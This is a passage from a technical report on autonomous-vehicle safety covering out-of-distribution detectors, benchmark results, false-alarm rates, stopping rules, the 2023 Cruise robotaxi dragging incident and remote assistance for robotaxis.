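The disagreement depends largely on how much learning about one danger helps a model handle others. In the earlier example with 100,000 kinds of danger, testing lengthened the interval between surprises only from 10,000 miles to about 10,500, because each kind needed its own fix. If the model also learned to handle nine related kinds from each one, the interval would be about 16,500 miles, still a modest gain. If it learned to handle 99 others, the interval would be about 1.5 million miles. Larger models could therefore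 make surprises far rarer, but only if they generalize very broadly. A team can measure this by leaving whole kinds of danger out of training and checking whether larger models handle them better.

Koopman suspects that end-to-end models are hard to correct. The weak link between reasoning and action supports this, because correcting a model's written reasoning may not change how it drives. So does the drop in performance at complex intersections after Liu and colleagues added more data. However, the controller for Alpamayo 1.5 reduced collisions without altering the model. End-to-end models can therefore be improved, but engineers have to retest everything else after each change.

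Current evidence favors Koopman's view of what a developer can rely on. More data often fixes a danger that the team has already identified, but nobody has shown that it removes enough of the unidentified ones. The best model averaged 5.06 out of 10 on rare scenes, so many unidentified dangers could remain.

### A worked choice for flooded roads

Suppose a team's car slows for deep water but does not stop. The team first checks whether the planner or the vision model was at fault and finds that the vision model mistook the water for a puddle.

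The team narrows down its recordings using flood warnings, road-closure reports and a map of low-lying roads, then runs a text search on those that remain. Shoeb and colleagues' method is less suited to this task, because a segmentation model may label water as road and therefore not flag it as unusual. Whole-frame search should work better here than for small objects, since a flood fills much of the image.

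The search finds 60 encounters with deep water in 15 storms. The team trains on 40 encounters from ten storms and keeps the 20 from the other five for testing, so no flood appears in both sets. People can't judge depth reliably from a photograph, so the team calculates it from the road heights in its map. If the edge of the water meets the road at a height of 12.0 metres and the road dips to 11.6 metres, the water is 40 centimetres deep at the bottom of the dip.

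The team also generates 2,000 flooded scenes by adding water to recordings of dry roads. It sets the water level, so it knows the depth. It then trains four versions of the model and compares them on real scenes only. All the figures are invented.

| Training data | Deep water recognized, of 20 | Puddles mistaken for deep water, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 4 | 5 |
| Plus 40 real encounters | 9 | 20 |
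| Plus the same 40, repeated 50 times | 11 | 150 |
| Plus 40 real encounters and 2,000 generated floods | 16 | 40 |

Repeating the real images in training helps the model detect only two more floods and causes many more false alarms. If a car meets a puddle every 100 miles, the model trained this way would stop needlessly about once every 3,300 miles. The model trained with generated floods would do so about once every 12,500 miles, and it recognizes more deep water.

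The team chooses the version with generated floods but does not yet let the cars rely on it. It succeeded in 16 of 20 encounters, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The team floods a closed track to measured depths, sends staffed cars out to film the next storms, and meanwhile keeps its driverless cars off roads that are likely to flood.

The developer may also want to use a world model to train the planner to stop for water. It should first check what the world model generates when the car drives into a deep flood. If the model's training videos rarely showed a car stalling in water, the model may show the car coming out safely on the other side.

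## Detecting unfamiliar input during operation

A team can collect or generate training images only for the dangers it has identified. For other dangers, the system needs a way to detect that its model may be wrong. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can flag a kangaroo on the road without recognizing it, because it only has to detect that the object differs from the training data.

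Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the driving model from separate algorithms wrapped around it. A built-in detector needs little extra computing, but its performance depends on the model it is supposed to check. A separate detector is more independent but takes more computing.

### Scores from the model's own output

The simplest detector uses the confidences that a classifier already produces. If p_k is the softmax confidence in category k, the score is:

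unfamiliarity = 1 − (highest p_k)

Softmax depends only on the differences between a classifier's raw scores, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the confidences unchanged. The energy score also uses their overall level. If z_k is the raw score for category k, then:

energy = −log Σ e^(z_k)

Energy is low when at least one category fits strongly and high when none does. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives these raw scores, which are invented:

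| Object | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian | 1 − highest confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in daylight | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.01 | −8.0 |
| Kangaroo | −4 | −3 | 2 | 0.01 | −2.0 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.50 | −7.7 |

For the pedestrian in daylight, the sum e² + e³ + e⁸ is about 3,008. The confidence in "pedestrian" is e⁸ / 3,008, or 0.99, and the energy is −log 3,008, or −8.0. The kangaroo's scores are all six points lower, so its confidence is the same but its energy is much higher. With a threshold of −5, the energy score flags only the kangaroo. The confidence score flags only the person with the bicycle, who resembles two familiar categories at once.

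A strange object does not always get low raw scores. The theorem on ReLU networks shows that the gap between the highest score and the rest can grow without limit far from the training data. If the highest score also grows, the energy falls, and stranger inputs look more familiar. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several such scores in which the highest confidence did best overall, though no score was best on every dataset and model.

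### Distance from the training data

Before a network assigns a category, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far the features f of a new input lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the mean μ and covariance matrix S of one class:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ))

The matrix S records how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that differs from the mean by 5 in both has a distance of √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5.02. Nearly all of this comes from the first feature, because a difference of 5 is ordinary for the second.

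Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied this distance to the class confidences of each pixel. They used three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and fitted a distribution to the correctly classified training pixels of each class. The system rejected pixels that lay too far from the distribution of their predicted class. Rejecting more pixels greatly reduced misclassification, even on images from other datasets, but left less of each image classified.

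Henriksson and colleagues suggest, as an example of a safety requirement, an error (1 − IoU) of at most 15% with at least 50% of pixels classified. An engineer would also have to specify which pixels may be left unclassified, since they could include the lane ahead.

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single oval cloud of features. That may be a poor fit for pedestrians, who can be standing, sitting or using a wheelchair. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by using the distance from f to its k-th closest training example. With k = 1, a single odd training image would make everything near it look familiar, so a larger k is safer. However, the system has to store the training features and search them for every new input.

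### Density models on features from pretrained networks

A density model estimates how common each combination of features is in the training data. A Gaussian mixture model does this with several oval clouds, each with its own weight π_k, mean μ_k and covariance S_k:

p(f) = Σ π_k × N(f; μ_k, S_k)

Here N is the bell-curve density. A normalizing flow is more flexible. It learns a reversible function g that turns the training features into a standard bell curve, and then calculates:

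log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J|

The matrix J contains the derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for how g stretches or compresses the space. With either model, a low log p(f) means the input is unfamiliar.

A density model can only detect differences that its input features preserve. A network trained to distinguish 19 street classes may discard the information that separates a kangaroo from a bush, so recent detectors use features from large vision models pretrained on varied images. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) trains normalizing flows on features from DINOv3, a general vision model whose parameters it leaves unchanged. It then uses a segmentation model, SAM3, to outline objects, and averages the scores within each outline so that the detector does not flag only half an object.

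Finally, SAFe cancels alarms in any region that SAM3 identifies as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes false alarms caused by things like a drawing on the pavement. It could also remove a correct alarm for floodwater or spilled oil if SAM3 labels the wet surface as road. The method is therefore better suited to detecting objects lying on the road than dangers in the road surface.

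### Disagreement among several models

Models that fit the training data equally well can give opposite outputs on a flooded road. A team can use this by training several models from different random starting values and measuring how much they disagree:

disagreement = H(average of the models' confidences) − average of H(each model's confidences)

H is the entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is zero when a model is certain. Suppose one model is 99% confident that a patch shows a person and another is 99% confident that it shows road. Their average prediction is 50% for each category, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.92 bits. If both models had given 50% to each category, the disagreement would be zero, because both predictions would show the same ambiguity.

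An ensemble of five models needs about five times the computing of one model, and models trained on the same images can all fail on the same inputs. A substitute that needs less computing randomly switches off parts of a single network. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods good enough for testing and for low-risk systems, but not for most safety-critical systems in operation.

### Training with sample outliers

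A detector can also learn from examples of unfamiliar things. In one common version, the team adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on ordinary images + λ × (−(1/K) Σ log p_k on outliers)

The second term is smallest when the model assigns equal confidence to all K categories, and λ sets the term's weight. The outliers are often objects cut from other photographs and pasted into street scenes.

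Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that detectors trained on images with pasted objects learn to flag unusual textures, and so miss a traffic cone or trash bin in the driving lane because such objects are ordinary at the roadside. They instead moved objects already in Cityscapes scenes onto the road, discarded implausible results by hand, and trained on more than 6,000 of these images.

### Flagging an image or marking an object

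A whole-image detector gives each frame one score for how unfamiliar it is, which works well for detecting fog, darkness or a dirty lens. An object-level detector, which scores each pixel or region, is better for detecting unfamiliar objects such as a kangaroo or a mattress on the road. A small object may barely change the score of a whole image, and a planner needs the object's location to steer around it.

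Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, argue for adding whole-image detection to pixel-level detection. They point out that pixel-level detectors still raise many false alarms, because any of an image's many pixels could trigger one. They also reason that when one part of an image is unfamiliar, other parts probably are too, so the system should reconsider the whole frame. Schmidt and colleagues use both types, scoring the whole image with nearest neighbours or a Gaussian mixture and using a separate segmentation model to look for unknown objects.

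### Measuring how well a detector works

The road-obstacle benchmarks mainly use two measures, FPR95 and average precision, both calculated over pixels. FPR95, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, is the share of familiar pixels the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Some papers also report AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing.

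Keser and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. A value of 16% in their paper means that the detector misses 16% of unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones.

A detector with a low FPR95 can still be wrong about most of what it flags. *ReinSeg* (2026) tests a detector on 194 million lidar points, of which only 87,499 belong to unfamiliar objects. On this data, a detector with an FPR95 of 1% would flag about 83,000 unfamiliar points and 1.9 million ordinary ones, so only 4% of the flagged points would actually be unfamiliar.

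### Where the road-obstacle benchmarks stand

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are the best-known benchmarks for finding unknown objects in road images. The "Lost and Found" part of Fishyscapes shows small real objects on German streets. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road. The table gives average precision, with FPR95 in brackets, from figures Mu and colleagues compiled in July 2026.

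| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Fishyscapes, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% (40.8%) | 5.0% (12.7%) | Not listed |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9% (11.6%) | 91.8% (0.5%) | 70.8% (6.3%) |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% (2.0%) | 93.2% (0.2%) | 74.8% (2.7%) |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9% (4.9%) | 95.3% (0.07%) | Not listed |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9% (54.3%) | 88.9% (0.3%) | 93.6% (0.5%) |
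| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% (2.5%) | 90.6% (0.07%) | 77.8% (11.6%) |

Results have improved greatly since 2022, especially on small obstacles. In September 2026, Delić and colleagues reported a new best result on the obstacle track. But no method in the table leads on every benchmark. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost and Found, yet on the anomaly track it wrongly flags more than half of the familiar pixels when set to detect 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost and Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

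Whether a method leads a benchmark also depends on which methods it is compared with. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 75.0% on Lost and Found, the highest among the methods it considers but well below PixOOD's 93.6%. The 75.0% result relied on text prompts for out-of-distribution objects, which help only if someone can anticipate what might appear.

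Scores for whole objects are much lower than scores for pixels. Mask2Anomaly, an earlier method, has an average precision of 93.3% and an FPR95 of 0.2% on the obstacle track, but *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an object-level F1 score of only 69.8% for it on the same track. Large obstacles contribute most of the pixels, so a detector can miss many small ones and still get a high pixel score. Even an FPR95 of 0.07% means about 1,400 wrongly flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image, enough to form a false obstacle if they are clustered.

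### Pretrained models against older methods

Keser and colleagues compared four pretrained vision models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO) with 20 baselines, including seven established detection methods, networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images. They fitted density models and simpler alternatives to features from the Cityscapes training images, then tested whether each detector could tell new Cityscapes images from unfamiliar ones, judging each image as a whole. They used none of the unfamiliar images for fitting.

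The best combination was a normalizing flow on features from Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects that match a text description. The table shows some of the results, converted to the share of unfamiliar images detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, where random alarms would detect 5%.

| Detector | Real small obstacles | Synthetic objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
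| Energy score | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 22% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| GradNorm, based on the network's gradients | 57% | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| ImageNet features with a flow | 56% | 47% | 65% | 95% |
| Grounding DINO features with a flow | 84% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The last two rows use the same type of network, so the difference between them comes from the pretraining. The first three rows use a smaller network trained on Cityscapes. The methods in those rows transfer badly to whole street images, but energy or nearest-neighbour scores might still be useful with better features.

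Strong changes to an image were generally easier to detect than subtle ones, whether synthetic or real. The best combination detected nearly all of the synthetic rain, which puts drops on the camera lens, compared with 65% of real footage from rainy conditions, which mostly shows wet roads. It detected 96% of real snow scenes but only 64% of images with light synthetic fog.

Several pretrained models also flagged every image from SegmentMeIfYouCan and from a dataset of Indian roads as unfamiliar. Those images differ from Cityscapes in location and camera as well as in content, so a model could flag them all without responding to any obstacles.

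Speed is another limit. The larger Grounding DINO network processed 16 full-resolution images a second on a data-centre graphics card. That is enough for one camera at ten frames a second, but a robotaxi has many cameras, and its computer also has to run other tasks. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or using smaller images.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains an unfamiliar danger, and a detector catches 95% of such frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 frames, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. In general, if a share b of frames is dangerous, r is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

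b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × a)

At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. With a false-alarm rate of one frame in 20, the detector raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one frame in 105,000.

Raising the threshold that far would lose most of the detections. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar frames at a 5% false alarm rate would catch only about 16% at the stricter threshold. Real scores need not follow bell curves, but the example shows why performance at a 5% false alarm rate is a poor guide to performance at a much lower rate.

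Test sets often don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in operation. *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Jhong and colleagues, 2024) sets its threshold using only familiar images. The method measures each image's distance from an average familiar image and places the threshold at, for example, the 90th percentile of those distances. At that setting, it flags about 10% of familiar frames by design, or about 3,600 an hour at ten frames a second.

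In one simulated test, half of the images were unfamiliar. A detector that flagged every image would get an F1 score of 67% on that test, and many of the methods tested scored about the same in some conditions. The best method averaged 84% over ten kinds of change, but its precision would be far lower on real roads, where unfamiliar images are rarer.

A much larger share of alarms is real when the detector is looking for covariate shift. If a car spends 1% of its time in fog, 16% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be real before any further filtering. Fog also lasts, so the system can wait for more evidence.

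### What combining frames can repair

A system can require several alarms in a short period before it reacts. Suppose it divides the video into half-second groups of five frames and reacts only if the detector flags at least four of them. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of a false reaction would be 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003 per group. With 7,200 groups an hour, the system would react falsely about once every 4.6 hours, compared with 1,800 times an hour if it reacted to every flagged frame. The detection rate for a danger visible in all five frames would rise from 95% to 97.7%.

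Errors in neighbouring frames often have the same cause, so they are not independent. For example, an unusual mural stays in view as the car approaches. Suppose one false alarm in ten, or 180 an hour, belongs to a run of 30 consecutive frames. That makes six runs an hour, and the four-out-of-five rule removes none of them. The system would then react falsely about six times an hour, nearly 30 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

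Misses also persist from frame to frame. A detector that gives a dark mattress on dark asphalt a low score in one frame will probably do so in the next. If the system waits half a second for more frames, a car at 65 mph travels about 15 metres in that time.

Longer averages work well for conditions that change slowly. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several time scales, from a sudden lighting failure to gradual changes such as plant growth around an agricultural robot. A rescue drone could average its scores over the hundreds of images from an entire flight. If the average shows that the light differs from the training data, planners know not to rely on the recall measured in daylight. The system makes one decision per flight, so with a 5% false-alarm rate it would wrongly flag one normal flight in 20.

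### Unfamiliar, dangerous and wrongly handled

One could object that even a detector without statistical errors measures the wrong thing, because an unfamiliar scene may be harmless and a system may misread a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling can make its neural network very uncertain, even though the ceiling is irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

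The table separates the three properties. The first three rows are illustrations, and the last is Waymo's fault from autumn 2025.

| Situation | Unfamiliar | Dangerous | Wrongly handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot meets a black ceiling and drives normally | Yes | No | No |
| Car stops for a kangaroo it cannot classify | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car slows beside parked cars that may hide a child | No | Yes | No |
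| Car drives past a stopped school bus | No | Yes | Yes |

Schmidt and colleagues accept part of the objection. They list risky situations that training data already covers, such as parked cars that may hide children, and say that these require a change in behaviour that no single image can trigger. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) provides evidence from real lidar data by examining where two models, trained for the same task with different learning methods, disagreed. The disagreements revealed systematic failures, most often in situations that seemed normal, so a detector that looked only for strange scenes would have missed many of them.

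Defenders of unfamiliarity detection can reply that a safety case covers only the conditions it was written for. Hodge and colleagues note that an unfamiliar input need not be unsafe, but engineers cannot guarantee that the system will handle it safely. On this view, an alarm means that the evidence for the system's safety no longer applies. That makes it reasonable to log the event, but braking at each alarm is hard to justify when the detector raises 1,800 false alarms an hour.

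Unfamiliarity also predicts errors to some extent. Keser and colleagues ranked images of Indian roads by familiarity and ran them through a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The network's mIoU was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The gain is modest for a filter that rejects three images in four, and the network still did badly on the images that passed.

A more direct approach is to predict the model's errors. Engineers can train a second model on the first model's recorded successes and failures or, as Bogdoll did, compare two differently trained models, which requires no labels. They can also tailor the detector to the task, so that it ignores ceilings and distant buildings but reacts to uncertainty about the path ahead.

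These detectors fit the purpose better, but they can miss failures too. A model trained on past failures may not recognize a new kind, since distribution shift affects it as well. Two models can also make the same mistake. An error predictor is best used for failures that recur, with an unfamiliarity score as a backup for inputs unlike anything either model has learned from. Neither method would necessarily have caught the school-bus fault, in which the car recognized the bus but made a wrong prediction about it.

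### What safety engineers can use detectors for

Hodge and colleagues find uses for these detectors throughout development and operation. While collecting data, engineers can use them to find mislabeled images and gaps in coverage. During testing, a cluster of unfamiliar inputs can show that the operational design domain is wider than the model's training supports, so the team must collect more data or narrow the domain. The team can also use how often and how accurately a detector flags such inputs as one of the criteria for releasing the software. In operation, a detector can trigger a fallback or a request for human help, and it can reveal gradual changes that require retraining and a revised safety case.

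Hodge and colleagues criticize researchers who treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of system safety, because a detector that is right 99% of the time can still leave serious hazards. Detectors remain weakest on inputs that look like the training data but mean something different. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it could take, which matters if the car must react within a fixed period. The review therefore recommends using a detector alongside other monitors that check the sensors, the model's outputs and the assumptions of the safety case, rather than relying on it as proof of safety.

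It also asks engineers to set a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. For a car, it makes sense to express the false-alarm rate per hour of driving. A team that wants to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in ten hours needs about 30 hours of representative driving without one. The detection rate is much harder to establish, because the team can measure it only on unfamiliar objects that someone thought to include in the test.

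## Choosing what the system does when it is unsure

An out-of-distribution alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, argue that beyond a measured amount of shift, a system should halt or hand control to a person. They tested a steering network on recorded driving-simulator images that they had brightened or darkened. Its steering became unsafe when they added somewhere between 40 and 80 to every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. A team could use such a limit to decide when to distrust the network. But halting can cause a crash and a person may take over too late, so the team also has to compare the possible responses.

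| Response | Time to take effect | Cost if there was no danger | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Under a second | A short delay | The car still reaches the danger |
| Take a cautious path | About a second | A short delay or detour | Every path the planner considers is unsafe |
| Stop in the lane | A few seconds | Blocked traffic, or a collision from behind | The car blocks an ambulance |
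| Pull over and stop | Seconds to minutes | An interrupted trip | The car moves when it should stay still |
| Ask a person | Seconds to many minutes | Staff time and a waiting car | Nobody is free, or the answer is wrong |
| Stay out of the conditions | Needs a decision in advance | Lost service | The conditions arise unexpectedly |
| Search the ground again (rescue) | Minutes to hours | Searchers' time | The second search misses the person for the same reason |

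Even a company that keeps its cars out of bad conditions needs another response ready, because fog, for example, can form during a trip.

### When to stop

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, M the cost of driving into it, and S the cost of a needless stop. Driving on has an expected cost of p × M, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S. The car should therefore stop when:

p × M > (1 − p) × S

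This is the same as p > S / (S + M). If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/10,001. The car should then stop for a shape with only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a person.

A needless stop on a quiet street delays a few people, but in a freeway lane it could cause a high-speed rear-end collision. If a needless stop is 200 times as bad there and M is unchanged, a miss is only 50 times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2%. A 1% chance of danger would justify stopping on the street but not in the freeway lane. The threshold would fall again if the car could stop more safely on a shoulder.

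Slowing down is often the best choice when the probability of danger is intermediate. Suppose that on the quiet street slowing reduces the loss in a real danger from 10,000 to 1,000, and that the loss is 0.2 for slowing needlessly and 1 for stopping needlessly. The car should slow down when p is above about 0.00002 and stop when it is above about 0.0008. Slowing also gives the car time to collect more images, which may show whether the danger is real.

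A threshold this low is hard to use. In the earlier example, the detector raised 1,800 false alarms an hour, and about one alarm in 5,300 was real, a probability of 0.00019. That is above a threshold of 0.0001, so the car would stop at every alarm and hardly move. The team would need a better detector or a second check before applying the rule to those alarms.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 objects scored as harmless are dangerous, a team needs about 30,000 independent examples, none of them dangerous.

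### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise dragging

When an automated vehicle cannot continue safely, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the term, the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk the car could achieve.

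In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably not reached one. If it has to wait there for human help, it may belong in level 3 of the standard, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car must be able to reach safety by itself.

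Moving to a better stopping place can also do harm. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. The Cruise car predicted that she would leave its lane in time and accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed it. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

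She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented that impact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off to reach a minimal risk condition at the side of the road. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped because it detected a slipping wheel, not because it detected her. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A remote agent connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

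The stopping rule also applies to a car deciding whether to move. If driving with a person underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay still unless the chance that someone is there is below about 1 in 10,000. This car had just hit something it treated as a possible person and had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, so the chance was far higher than that.

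Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. That may be a fair defence of the first impact, but the car could have stayed still without knowing where she was. Koopman (2024) writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi* that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly. His account relies on partly redacted reports that Cruise commissioned, so it may be too favourable to the company.

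California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, after the company failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### Planning for disagreement among models

The stopping rule needs a probability, but models can give very different ones for an unfamiliar scene. Robust imitative planning, an early method from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, uses that disagreement to choose a cautious path. The researchers trained several models on recordings of expert driving. Each model k estimates how likely an expert would be to follow path y in scene x, written q_k(y|x). The planner chooses the path with the best worst-case score:

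chosen path = the y that maximizes min over k of log q_k(y|x)

Suppose a mattress lies in the lane. In this invented example, scores closer to zero are better:

| Path | Model A | Model B | Model C | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | −1 | −8 | −7 | −8 |
| Swerve left | −9 | −1 | −8 | −9 |
| Slow down and edge past | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

With model A alone, the car would drive straight on, and with model B it would swerve. The method instead has the car slow down and edge past, a plan to which no model assigns a very low likelihood. A milder version uses the models' average score for each plan instead of the worst.

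The researchers trained the models in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts not found there. The table shows how often the simulated car reached its destination without a violation or crash.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Best score among the models | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
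| Worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Planning for disagreement helped on every layout, but the car still failed at most of the roundabouts. Like other ensemble methods, it doesn't protect against mistakes that all the models share.

Disagreement about the chosen path was also a useful warning four seconds before a crash. An extended version therefore switches to an expert's path when disagreement passes a threshold, and learns from that path. Success rates rose as the expert gave more demonstrations. But the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which needed no time to assess the situation. Filos and colleagues also warn that the model may lose earlier skills as it learns new ones.

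Driving research has since moved towards much larger models with broad pretraining, such as Alpamayo. The controller for Alpamayo 1.5 also compares alternative versions of a plan, but it does not choose based on the worst case. Companies that run commercial services get help from people.

### What remote assistance requires

Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that the company's remote assistance agents do not continuously watch the cars, and that a car can reject their advice. When a car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends a remote agent a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks whether it can carry out the plan safely.

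Most companies do not let remote agents steer or brake. Tesla's agents can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office summarizes replies from seven companies. At Waymo, only the event response team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

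Koopman argues that robotaxis cannot currently operate safely in general use without such help, and that this help works only if four conditions hold. The car must detect when it needs help. The agent must understand the scene, have the time and authority to resolve the situation, and give the right answer. If each condition held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 81%.

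Getting a car to recognize when it should request remote help is an unsolved technical problem, because models can have high confidence in wrong interpretations of their inputs. The Cruise car moved off without requesting help. All seven companies refused to give Markey data on how often their cars request it, which would help outsiders judge how well the cars recognize when they need it. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That suggests its cars now handle those obstacles better, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

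To understand a scene, an agent may need to see what happened before the request. A live view may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. Cruise's car first sent its agents a three-second video that showed only the collision. A longer recording arrived about three minutes after the impact, but it left out the dragging.

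The time available depends partly on the connection. May Mobility reported a typical one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 back. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives medians of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Tesla and Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, gave no figures.

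Those delays matter most when someone drives remotely. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. When a stopped car sends an agent a question, the delays matter much less than the time the agent takes to understand the scene, which Koopman says could be tens of seconds or more. Markey had also asked how long a request waits before a person starts on it, but the published figures mostly measure signal delay, not this wait.

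Staffing affects that wait. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis in early 2026, or one for every 43 cars, and that about half of its agents were in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that the agents there need only a local driving license. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so moving the work to the United States would not have prevented that mistake, though knowledge of American traffic rules is still relevant.

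### Why operators think the arrangement works

Companies argue that a wrong or late answer from an agent should not make the car unsafe. Aurora (2026) wrote to Markey that if no agent responds, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional and Nuro describe similar responses to a lost connection in letters published with Aurora's. The companies also say the vehicle will reject unsafe advice.

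This argument is strong when the car can check the advice with its own sensors. If an agent approves a path and a cyclist then enters it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. The argument is much weaker when the car asked because it could not interpret something. A car that doesn't know whether a bus has active signals has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Training and supervision make wrong answers less likely. Motional's remote assistance agents train for about 60 days. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and the company turns poorly handled requests into training simulations. Aurora requires its agents to have five years of driving history and a clean record. Motional says remote assistance has not contributed to any crash or near miss, but people outside the company can't judge how strong that evidence is without knowing the number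 of requests.

Remote assistance also lets a company keep its cars cautious, since a car can request help with a doubtful case instead of guessing. This seems reasonable for isolated problems, but it is much less reliable when many cars need help at once because of the same event.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

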